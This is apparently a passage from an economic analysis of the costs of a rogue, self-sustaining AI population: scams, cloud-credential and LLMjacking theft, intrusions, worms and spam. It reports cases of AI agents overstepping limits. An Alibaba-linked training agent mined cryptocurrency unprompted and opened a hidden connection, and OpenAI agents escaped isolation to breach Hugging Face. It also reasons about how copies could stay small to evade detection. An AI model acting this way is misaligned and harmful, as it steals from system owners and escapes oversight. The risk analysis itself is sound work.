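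SecureWorld calls the $893 million a minimum, since many victims never notice the AI. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it believed were caught in cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. Such victims are unlikely to know whether AI was involved. If the insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study are typical, AI now plays some part in most romance baiting, so the true share for that crime could be well over half.

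But the harm AI has caused could be less than $893 million. That figure counts losses in scams that involved AI, and many of the victims would have lost their money anyway, to a scammer who wrote his own messages. Nobody knows how many of the scams would have failed without AI.

There is also no sign of the long tail in these complaints. The average loss is about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints to the FBI. Investment fraud dominates the AI cases, which pushes the average up. Someone who has lost $10 is also unlikely to report it to the FBI, so a wave of tiny thefts could be under way without showing up in this data.

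### Getting hold of the money

None of these trials tested the last step of a scam, which is moving the money to where the victim's bank cannot recover it. Criminals commonly pay a cut to money mules, people who let stolen funds pass through their own bank accounts, but banks close those accounts.

As the labour cost of a scam falls, the other costs matter more in determining who is worth robbing. Suppose that one target in 200 pays, money mules keep 20% of each theft, and each theft uses up $20 worth of accounts. For a human gang that spends $5 in labour on each approach, these extra costs raise the smallest profitable theft from $1,000 to $1,275, an increase of just over a quarter. For an AI that spends $0.05 on computing, they raise it from $10 to $37.50, almost four times as much.

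Other costs don't fall either. The insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents they used to set up dating and social media profiles. Heiding and colleagues estimate that domain names cost a phisher about a cent per email, because spam filters start blocking a domain after about 100 messages.

An AI would find some parts of running a scam harder than a person would. It cannot walk into a bank or show its own passport, so it has to borrow, buy or fake an identity every time. It has to recruit money mules remotely, and there is little it can do if one of them keeps the money. Scam compounds control their workers with threats and violence and buy protection from local officials, which would also be harder for an AI.

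Cryptocurrency removes part of the problem, because victims of romance baiting buy the coins and send them without a mule. Human gangs then have to turn the coins into cash, and Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in cryptocurrency over four years. A rogue population could skip the conversion to cash if it found a computing provider that takes cryptocurrency. But talking someone through their first purchase of cryptocurrency takes a lot of work for $10, and a bank can still refuse the payment. A retired doctor of 85, one of the older volunteers who clicked on an email from Heiding and Lermen, had recently come close to losing money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

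Freedom from arrest would give a rogue AI population little advantage over human scammers, since police catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators of these scams, according to Gressel and colleagues. Freedom from raids would matter more, because governments have begun to break up scam compounds and a dispersed population has no building to raid. It would also have no wages to pay and no staff to train or guard. If it ran on open-weight models, no AI company could close its account.

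### Filters and wary targets

Software already scans most email before people read it. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails when asked whether each one was suspicious. A filter that good would cut p by a factor of about 36 and raise the AI's threshold in the third row of the table from $4 to more than $140. The model also cleared all 18 genuine emails in the test, but 18 is far too few to show that it rarely flags genuine email. A filter that wrongly blocked one genuine email in ten would have a fair chance of passing the same test, and no office would accept that error rate. Scammers can also test their emails on the same models before sending them.

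Friendly chats contain much less for filters to detect. Gressel and colleagues ran three widely used content filters over 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. The filters never flagged the scam itself, though they flagged some conversations for harmless remarks. A tool that followed a conversation over weeks might do better, because it could detect when a new friendship turns to talk of investments.

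People may become more suspicious, but the studies give little reason to think this will protect them. Several participants in the WhatsApp trial wondered whether their partner was an AI, but nearly all of them accepted its denial. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. They consider reaching people a bigger obstacle, since platforms control who can open an account and write to strangers.

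### Phishers compete for the same money

There is also an argument that cheaper phishing would lower the total amount stolen. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishers to fishing fleets on an open sea. The money available to steal is limited and replenishes slowly. Each theft reduces it, possibly by more than the sum stolen, because the victim becomes careful with whatever is left. Nobody can keep new phishers out, so more join until the average one earns no more than in another job.

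As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the average phisher would earn $100 an hour if hardly anyone else were phishing, and that this falls by $1 for every million hours that phishers collectively work each year. If an hour of phishing costs $30 in time and equipment, phishers will keep joining until they work 70 million hours a year and earn $30 an hour, or $2.1 billion in total. If automation cuts the cost to $10, they will work 90 million hours and earn $10 an hour, or only $900 million in total. The total falls because phishers draw on the same pool of victims, so the extra hours reduce what other phishers earn by more than they bring in.

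But that result depends on how much phishing already takes place. If the cost falls from $80 an hour to $60, effort rises from 20 million to 40 million hours and total theft rises from $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion. Cheaper phishing reduces total theft only if phishers already work more than the 50 million hours that maximize it in this example. Herley and Florêncio believed that phishers had passed that point, and Herley told Dark Reading, for its article *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, that more automation would mean lower returns.

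Recent figures don't look like those of an overfished pool of victims. Complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025, while AI was making such scams cheaper to run. Better reporting may explain some of the rise, but a more important reason is probably that the pool can grow. In 2008 phishers mostly wanted passwords to online accounts, and investment scams have since reached life savings that those phishers could not. Cheap labour enlarges the pool again by adding the long tail of less profitable targets, and better persuasion adds people who used to be too careful to fall for scams. Overfishing is more plausible within a single kind of scam, after its targets have seen it many times.

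A rogue population would push each kind of scam further towards that point than people do. A human phisher gives up when another job pays better, but a copy could continue as long as its thefts covered its computing costs. Copies would also drive out many human phishers. The total stolen might rise or fall, but there would be more attempts, and recipients have to filter, read or doubt each one, so the harm ratio of fraud would rise from its present low level.

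## What does stolen computing power cost its owners?

A rogue population could also steal the computing power it needs instead of running scams. The closest precedents are cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, and cloud account hijacking, in which they break into a customer's account with a company that rents out computers and run up charges in the customer's name. GovAI's $500 billion baseline captures little of this harm because it leaves out stolen processing time.

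### How a theft becomes a bill

Cloud theft usually starts with a leaked credential, such as the key that a company's software uses to identify itself to a cloud provider. Developers sometimes leave these keys in public code, where thieves find them. The provider can't tell a thief with a valid key from the customer, so it supplies whatever machines or AI models the thief requests and charges the account. This continues until the customer notices or the provider's systems suspend the account, and the customer then disputes the bill.

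In February 2026, someone used a stolen API key to send $82,314 worth of requests to Google's Gemini models in two days. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* reports that the key belonged to three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month. The bill equalled about 38 years of that spending. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that Google had not reduced the bill by early March. The account of the theft comes from the developers.

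Other customers have described similar thefts on Google's developer forum, though nobody has verified their stories. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), the charges built up within 40 minutes on a project that had been idle for months, and Google's systems suspended it soon afterwards. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a family that runs a tyre shop in Brazil reports a $14,000 bill and says the billing data took ten hours to appear. At the first customer's rate of $9,000 an hour, a ten-hour delay would allow $90,000 of charges before the customer could see any. Disputes take much longer, as in another thread titled *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*.

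### Where the $53 comes from

The best-known estimate of the harm ratio for cryptojacking comes from Sysdig, a cloud security company. In *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, Lang (2022) studied TeamTNT, a group (possibly one man) that reportedly took over more than 10,000 servers and other systems to mine Monero, a hard-to-trace cryptocurrency. Lang estimated that victims paid $53 for every $1 the thief earned.

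Sysdig calculated this figure rather than taking it from victims' bills. It found ten of the group's digital wallets, which had received about 40 Monero, worth some $8,100 in April 2022. It then tested various machines on Amazon's cloud service and found that mining one Monero typically costs about $11,000 in rent. At that price, mining 40 coins would cost $440,000, close to Sysdig's figure of $430,000 for the cost to victims.

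Sysdig may have missed some wallets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make*. If so, its totals for victims' costs and thieves' earnings are both too low, but the ratio between them is unaffected, because Sysdig calculated the cost from the number of coins. The ratio is the cost of renting enough computing power to mine one coin, divided by the coin's price, which was then about $200. If the price doubled and nothing else changed, the ratio would halve.

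A more serious problem with the $430,000 figure is that many victims may have paid nothing extra. A company that rents a server by the hour usually pays the same whether the processor is busy or idle. TeamTNT spread by taking over servers that were already running, and Lang says only that it would probably want to use stolen credentials to start new ones. The $430,000 is therefore better understood as the rental value of the stolen time, or $43 for each of the 10,000 machines. A company whose server was otherwise idle lost less than that. The full $53 applies when a thief rents new machines on the victim's account. ADMIN Magazine's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure* (2023) cites a Google report in which a single such attack could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars within days.

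The ratio is high because mining on rented machines loses money. Miners worldwide compete for a limited supply of new coins, so income from mining tends to settle near the costs of whoever has the cheapest hardware and electricity. Renting cloud machines costs much more, because the rent also covers buildings, staff, spare capacity and the provider's profit. Belak, also of Sysdig, notes that the servers and power for mining typically cost more than the mining earns. Thieves still profit because the victim pays the $53 it costs to earn them $1.

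### Thieves who want the computing itself

A rogue AI would gain more from a stolen machine by running on it than by mining cryptocurrency. If it takes computing time that it would otherwise have rented for $1,000, it saves $1,000 and the owner loses about the same, so the harm ratio is close to 1 before any response costs. To earn $1,000 by mining, it would have to use about $53,000 worth of cloud time. A rogue population would therefore run on any machine good enough for its model and mine only on the others.

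Human thieves already steal access to commercial AI models, a practice called LLMjacking, and the victim pays for every token the model reads or writes. Sysdig says it coined the term in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports that about 95% of the prompts in one set the company captured were for role-play, so those users wanted the model's output and weren't interested in cryptocurrency mining.

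The same article put the possible cost to a victim at over $46,000 a day with an older Claude model, and two to three times that with a newer one. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reports a later Sysdig estimate of up to $100,000 a day and one victim who owed $30,000 after three hours. By November 2026, Google and Mandiant, its incident-response business, had seen real companies charged more than $100,000 in a single day. In some attacks the bill reached $1 million before the thieves lost access, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). The $46,000 was a calculation of what a theft could cost, while Google's figures are charges that thieves actually ran up, so comparing them doesn't show that the cost has doubled since 2024.

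There is better evidence that the business has become more organised. Google found some groups that break into companies and others that resell the access. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. If its customers used only as much as legitimate subscribers, the thieves would collect between 24 and 60 cents for each dollar's worth of stolen computing, against about 2 cents from mining cryptocurrency. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, and this difference would explain why.

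But the resellers' harm ratio may be much higher than those prices suggest. One supplier to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. Jet Night would need roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much. People who pay a flat fee have no reason to economise, and neither would a rogue AI using a stolen key. If it spent $100 of a victim's money on a top model for work that a $10 open-weight model could have done, the ratio would be 10. When thieves use the computing power themselves instead of reselling it, the ratio is therefore at least about 1, and wasteful use can push it well above that.

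Business Standard (2026) describes a variant that the security company CrowdStrike calls cost harvesting, in which the attacker uses the victim's AI account only to run up the bill. The ratio has no upper limit in this case. A population trying to sustain itself would gain nothing from cost harvesting, but the destructive copies in Ånestrand's story might do it.

Some computing power is available without a stolen key. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that give other software access to free AI chat services, usually against the services' terms. Of these projects, 93% were created in 2026. They draw on 64 services, and about a fifth of the routes they use can switch between accounts to use several free allowances. The AI companies bear the cost, not their customers. The study counted projects rather than usage,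 so the size of the loss is unknown. Free access would suit the agents described in *Personality self-replicators*, which use a model hosted elsewhere.

Other owners run AI models on their own servers and leave those servers open to the internet. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a count of 152,137 such servers over a year, although a search tool finds only about 20,000 at any one time. The researchers set up four decoys that looked like working AI servers and recorded 290,887 interactions in 84 days. Most came from automated programs checking what was there, but some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency mining software. On a real server, that software would use the owner's electricity and slow the machine, and the owner might never notice.

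### An agent that mined without being asked

At least one AI agent has mined cryptocurrency without being told to. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training an agent to complete programming tasks by trial and error. One morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some was probing the internal network.

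The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals, so the team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with times when the agent was running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused it. The agent had diverted graphics processors from training to mining. It had also opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the firewall's protection against incoming traffic.

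The team says that none of its prompts asked for mining and that the tasks didn't require it. It mentions higher operating costs but gives no figure for them or for the coins. The agent didn't copy itself or use the proceeds to stay running, so this was not a rogue population. The case is still evidence that an AI can start stealing computing power without a criminal suggesting it. The firewall caught the mining, which hadn't shown up in the training curves.

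### Why small thefts last

Owners notice a theft when it stands out from their normal use. If a company spends $10,000 a day on cloud services, an extra $20 is within the usual daily variation. The Mexican developers spent about $6 a day, so the same $20 would have more than quadrupled their costs. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that thieves who use few tokens may "fly under the radar", whereas 2 billion tokens a day may show up as a spike. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, says cryptojackers increasingly prefer staying hidden to using a lot of computing power.

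Cryptocurrency mining is easier to spot than stolen access to a hosted model at the same scale, according to MSSP Alert, because mining makes the victim's processors work noticeably harder. Stolen access doesn't affect the victim's own machines, so the only sign may be in the usage records or the bill.

A rogue population would have a stronger reason than most criminals to keep its thefts small. Someone who mines cryptocurrency on stolen computers can take as much computing power as possible in one night and keep the coins, but AI copies can't save computing time for later. They need it every day, so a large theft that ends after eight hours leaves them looking for somewhere else to run.

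Suppose a rogue AI population needs $20,000 worth of computing a day and takes $20 a day from each of 1,000 companies. If each theft lasts 90 days, the population must break into about 11 new accounts a day to replace the ones it loses. Each victim loses $1,800 in computing. If it also spends $1,000 on investigation and repair, its total loss is about 1.6 times the value of the stolen computing. Suppose better monitoring then ends each theft after ten days. Each victim loses only $200 in computing but still spends $1,000 on the response, so its total loss is 6 times the value of what was stolen. The population also needs 100 new victims a day, which raises the total cost to all victims from about $31,000 a day to $120,000. Faster detection reduces that total only if the population shrinks because it can't replace lost accounts fast enough.

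### Household devices, cloud accounts and data-centre chips

The closest available measure of how long removal takes on household devices comes from the Mirai botnet. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that when internet providers quarantined customers with infected devices, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notice. Those figures are probably too optimistic for a rogue AI. Restarting a device removes Mirai, which may be why so many infections disappeared without any notice, but a model saved to the device's storage could survive a restart. A provider also has to find an infection before it can quarantine the customer. In 14 days, the 9-billion-parameter model that Anthropic tested could set itself up on six more devices, one after another, even if each took 51 hours, the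 slow end of Anthropic's estimate.

There is much less evidence about data-centre chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) calls them "a clear, high-value target", but The Korea Times notes that the paper's experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. The Alibaba-linked case is the only theft of computing power from such chips described here, and the thief already had inside access.

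| Source | Cost to the owner | Time to detection | Usefulness for running a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household device | Electricity, a slower device, perhaps a replacement for about $55 | The owner may never notice; a provider's quarantine can remove most infections in two weeks | Small models only, and slowly |
| Cloud account | From a few dollars to over $100,000 a day | Under an hour for some large spikes; possibly months for small thefts | The best commercial models at full speed, until someone revokes access |
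| Data-centre chips | Rent, or the work the chips would have done | Not measured; a firewall raised the alarm in the Alibaba-linked case | Large open-weight models, if the thief controls enough linked chips |

Cryptojacking is a poor guide to the last column, because mining needs almost no communication between machines. Each machine makes guesses on its own and sends a short message when it finds a good one, so ten slow machines earn about as much as one that is ten times faster. But a large language model's parameters all have to fit in memory, and if several machines each hold some of them, each token has to pass through every machine in turn. In Anthropic's TV-box test, each of the 15 boxes held two of the model's layers, and together the boxes produced a token about every two and a half seconds.

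GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that completed the whole replication test, takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware. Running it would require at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, or more than 330 boards like Saxton's, with 3 gigabytes free on each. If each board were as slow as one of the TV boxes, generating a single token would take nearly a minute. Experts also told Live Science that transferring a file the size of the one in Palisade's experiment, about 119 gigabytes, would probably stand out on a monitored company network. Zhou and Freeman point out that a worm could instead download the model again from a public site, which might look more like ordinary use.

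A thief who can mine cryptocurrency on 10,000 hijacked servers couldn't necessarily run a capable model on them, because the servers may lack the memory and fast links it needs. Mining is a better precedent for a small model that fits on one machine, because each copy can work alone, as a miner does. A stolen key avoids the problem, since the cloud provider supplies the memory and fast links and the thief only sends and receives text. But stolen keys are also the easiest source of computing power to cut off. Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys.

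## What would constant break-ins cost?

A rogue AI has to break into a machine to hijack it, so the owner has to deal with the break-in as well as the theft. Most break-ins do little damage, but a very few cost billions. A million intrusions a year at $1,000 each would cost victims about $1 billion every year. One $10 billion attack every ten years would average the same, but most years would have no such loss. A single year's damage total would therefore usually include only the small intrusions.

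### The bill when nothing is missing

A company that discovers an intruder doesn't know at first what the intruder did. Staff have to check each machine's activity records to work out which files and passwords the intruder could reach. They often wipe and rebuild the affected machines, because that is safer than searching for everything the intruder may have left behind. The services that ran on those machines stop in the meantime. The company also has to replace any exposed passwords and keys. If the machines held personal data, the law may require the company to notify the people concerned.

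Suppose a rogue AI runs on a small firm's server for a week and gains $20 worth of computing. The firm pays a technician $600 to check and rebuild the server, and loses $400 worth of work while it is off. The harm ratio is about 50. If the firm had never noticed, the ratio would have been about 1. These numbers are invented, but they are of the same order as those for the typical harmful incident in the British survey.

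A break-in can cost far more when the machine holds other people's data. In 2017 attackers copied the records of about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax, which had missed one old application when it installed a security update. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) reports that Equifax took 76 days to notice. The company paid at least $380 million to compensate users, or about $2.60 per person, lost three senior executives and rebuilt its security division. A rogue AI that used such a server only for its processor might never open the files, but the company would still have to find out whether it had, and might have to notify everyone if it couldn't tell.

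### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented clean-up after an intrusion by AI agents took place in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

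The intruders did little direct damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. It still closed the security hole, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the exposed credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also checked its published software, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to the police. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) says a later report on the attack ran to 23 pages.

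Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. If that took five minutes each, every million users who did it would together have spent about 83,000 hours. Estimates can easily miss this time because no single user loses enough to report.

Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't include the cost of the clean-up. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources. He wanted these to strengthen the defences of everyone who uses the platform, so the figure is a poor guide to the company's own losses. OpenAI had costs too. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, wrote independent reports. Meta has since admitted to a case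 of its own, according to ITPro, and so has Anthropic, whose models breached three organisations.

All of these were laboratory agents, and none was part of a self-sustaining population. Some researchers object even to calling them rogue. Vishal Misra of Columbia University says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that they "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. That is a fair objection to using the case as evidence that rogue populations are coming, but it matters less for the cost, because Hugging Face had to do the same cleanup whatever caused the agents' behavior.

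Unlike the models that attacked Hugging Face, a rogue population would have no owner who could come forward. Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Delangue could then meet OpenAI's executives and demand the agents' complete records. The victim of a rogue AI would have no one to ask for records or compensation, and might never learn whether the intruder had copied its data.

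### Rare attacks that destroy data

The worst past attacks came from worms that encrypted or wiped the data on every machine they reached. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a peer-reviewed report for GovAI, estimate that in 2017 WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They know of no other such worm since 2009 that did at least $1 billion. That works out to roughly a 13% chance of such an attack each year, and about a one in four chance that a decade passes without one. The average damage is on the order of $1 billion a year, but NotPetya accounts for about $10 billion of the $11 billion total, so the average depends almost entirely on one event.

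To estimate how AI might change this risk, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in mid-2025, and thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered a second round that winter. The survey asked about "elite exploits", which take control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. Respondents had to assume that, by the end of 2025, AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such an exploit within three months, and that the AI models were open-weight and had no safeguards.

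| Forecast for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage from data-destroying worms, with no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage if AI has the assumed ability | $67 billion | $33 billion |
| Chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more, if AI has the assumed ability | 41% | 15% |

Halstead and Righetti summarise the increase in expected damage as two- to fivefold. They consider the figures in the first row implausible because those figures are at least ten times the historical average. The figures are probably so high because small probabilities of enormous losses can greatly raise an expected value. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage, and nobody has the experience to distinguish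 a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

The two- to fivefold rise is more believable than the dollar amounts. Applied to the historical average, it would add about $1 billion to $4 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti's own model, which multiplies the chance that someone is able and willing to attack by the likely damage, gives an increase of $1 billion to $10 billion. But a single bad year could be much worse than the average, since they estimate that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms would cause around $100 billion in damage.

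Their model deals with people who use AI to write a worm. It excludes worms that build botnets or change their own code after release, which are the kinds a rogue population would most resemble. The respondents' median forecasts put the assumed ability around 2030 or later, but they answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which is much better at exploiting software flaws. Halstead and Righetti now think those forecasts look conservative, so the ability may arrive earlier.

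### Would the copies destroy their own hosts?

A rogue AI can't run on a computer it has wiped, and a large attack would also send every defender looking for it. Human criminals have learned to avoid that kind of attention. According to Halstead and Righetti, the Conficker worm spread so widely that the Ukrainian group behind it found it "too hot to use".

Worms have also been a poor way to collect ransoms. WannaCry demanded payment to unlock files, but its Bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000. If it did $1 billion of damage, its harm ratio was 4,000. Murphy and Stone put the losses at more than $4 billion, which would make the ratio 16,000. Errors in WannaCry's payment system kept its income down, but North Korea, which released it, has earned far more from targeted thefts, including one of up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

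Ransom attacks on chosen victims would make more sense for a rogue population, which could lock the files on machines too weak to run a model and leave the useful ones alone. Criminals prefer a few rich victims partly because negotiating with thousands of poor ones takes too much work. Cheap AI labour would make that less of an obstacle, as it does for scams. Most of the cost of such attacks would also come from restoring systems rather than paying ransoms, and the FBI's $32 million figure for 2025 leaves out restoration costs.

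A few copies might destroy data even if nearly all copies had good reason not to. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 99% chance that at least one hobbyist hacker would be willing to release a destructive worm in a given year, if able to. The estimate is that high mainly because there are about a million hobbyists. They put the chance at 4% for organised criminal groups, which are far fewer and have more to lose. If only one copy in 10,000 was destructive, a population of 100,000 would still include ten destructive copies. A lack of ability would hold those ten back, but a better open-weight model could give them that ability.

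Damage can also happen by accident. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine, and it spread around the world. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents passed messages through an internal software service and used it so heavily that it went down. A company that depended on the service would have lost working time even though nothing had attacked it.

### Were badly defended firms safe only because nobody bothered?

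The likely number of small intrusions depends partly on why there aren't more already. Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations with poor security have escaped serious attacks mainly because attacking them was not profitable. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. A break-in took hours of skilled work, skilled attackers were scarce, and some of them feared arrest. It therefore made sense for attackers to pass over small firms with little to steal, and for those firms to spend little on defence.

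Murphy and Stone say AI would weaken all three protections. It does the skilled work cheaply, lets untrained people attempt attacks, and removes many of the clues investigators use to identify an attacker. A self-sustaining population would weaken the protections further, because it would benefit from taking over the firm's computers even if the firm had no money.

The argument explains only part of the present situation. Many small firms already receive phishing emails, but they have mostly escaped intruders who keep trying after the first attempt fails. Criminals may also hold back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is hard to maintain as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers can't predict how much damage they will do.

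The main counterargument is that AI also finds and fixes flaws cheaply. Halstead and Righetti give 2026 evidence for both sides, most of it reported by Anthropic and not independently verified. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, it found 14 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, about a fifth as many as Mozilla had fixed in the previous year. It was much worse at turning the Firefox flaws into working attacks, succeeding only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos later succeeded 181 times. In another test, Mythos produced demonstration attacks for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the fix's release.

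Users take much longer than 31 minutes to install a fix. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of them had done so after about 100 days. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of popular software now install fixes within two weeks to three months, though they lack good recent data. They expect better AI to help attackers most during the delay before users install a fix. Defenders should start to benefit after six to twelve months, once developers have used AI to remove flaws before release and the new software has replaced the old. WannaCry is an encouraging precedent because newer software protected people without any special effort on their part. Most victims ran Windows 7, and Microsoft knew of no infected computer running Windows 10.

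AI has also made responding to an attack faster. Hugging Face used it to detect the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to help, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Anthropic's replication test, and ran it on its own hardware, which few small firms could do.

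Large companies may therefore end up better off while small ones suffer more break-ins. Gulf News notes that Google could strengthen its defences against AI attacks, while smaller companies, schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to install fixes and build defences. Every published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so faster fixing can make machines that nobody updates less safe. A rogue population can keep running if it controls enough of these machines.

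## What do spam, bot traffic and fake clicks cost?

A hijacked machine that is too weak to run a useful model can still send email, load web pages and click on advertisements. A single message or click does almost no harm, so the cost comes from their volume and from the defenses people run to block them.

### One sale in 12.5 million emails

The best measurement of what spam earns comes from *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). The researchers infiltrated Storm, a working botnet that spread through spam, by running eight of the machines that passed orders to its other computers. They changed the links in the outgoing emails so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website.

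Over 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million of the altered emails, advertising an online pharmacy. Only 28 people went on to the purchase page, and their orders would have come to $2,731.88. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails at the time, so a pharmacy paying that price would have spent more than $25,000 to earn less than $3,000. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were selling the pills themselves, which would have let them avoid that fee by using machines they had already hijacked. A rogue AI population would also be able to send spam from hijacked machines without paying a spammer.

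The team estimated that it saw about 1.5% of Storm's activity. Scaling its sales up to the whole botnet gives roughly $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if the emails had continued at the same rate. That is far below the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM researcher had claimed for Storm. But 28 sales is a small sample, and the team warned strongly against applying its rates to other spam.

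Storm's emails recruited machines at a much higher rate than they sold pills. In two other campaigns, which tried to get people to install the botnet's software, 541 machines ran the researchers' harmless substitute, or about one for every 220,000 emails. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could add 3,500 to 8,500 machines a day. A rogue population that keeps losing hosts might find the new machines more useful than the income from pill sales.

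### Is the harm ratio really 100?

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so the harm ratio, meaning costs divided by revenue, was about 100.

The ratio of 100 is calculated correctly, but its two figures may not cover the same countries. The article's abstract gives the $20 billion as an American cost, while the passage quoted in Hern's *The economics of spam* (2012) gives it as a worldwide one. If the cost is only American, the worldwide ratio must be higher, because the spammers' income is already a worldwide figure. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, puts that income at about $300 million, which would lower the ratio to 67. The figure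 of 100 is therefore reasonable only as an order of magnitude.

The Storm data show how the ratio gets so high. If filters had stopped 99% of the pharmacy emails and people had spent three seconds deleting each of the other 3.5 million, they would have spent about 2,900 hours in total. At $20 an hour, that time would be worth $58,000, or 21 times what the spammers would have earned. Without filters, it would be worth $5.8 million, over 2,000 times the spammers' earnings. Filters prevent most of this harm but also cost money, so the total for spam includes servers and anti-spam services as well as people's time.

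### How spam became a fixed cost

Spammers adapted to each new defence. When mail servers began to refuse email from known spam addresses, spammers moved to hijacked computers with clean records, which drove the growth of large botnets. When filters began to look for familiar wording, spammers wrote software that varied every message. They also sent more email. By 2008, according to one estimate that Kanich and colleagues cite, they were sending over 120 billion spam emails a day, and a widely used blacklist held 4 to 6 million addresses at any one time.

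Most users now see little spam because their email provider deals with it. The provider still has to receive each message, check it and store or reject it, whether or not spammers sell anything. According to the passage Hern quotes, spam meant that email servers needed more than five times as much capacity as they would have without it.

That multiple is probably lower today. Kaspersky (2026), which sells email protection, classed 44.99% of the email in its 2025 data as spam. At that share, providers handle about 1.8 messages in total for every genuine one. If a rogue population doubled spam, the share would rise to about 62%. Providers would need more servers but no new kind of defence.

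Spam that gets past filters would be more expensive. Digitopoly quotes the paper's claim that without filtering users would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of more than $1 trillion. The trillion is hard to believe as a forecast, since most people would give up on email before spending that much time deleting spam. But the two figures imply that filters stop about 99% of spam and that the remaining 1% costs users at least $10 billion. If better-written messages cut the filters' success rate to 98%, twice as much spam would get through and users would lose about another $10 billion, even if the amount of spam sent stayed the same.

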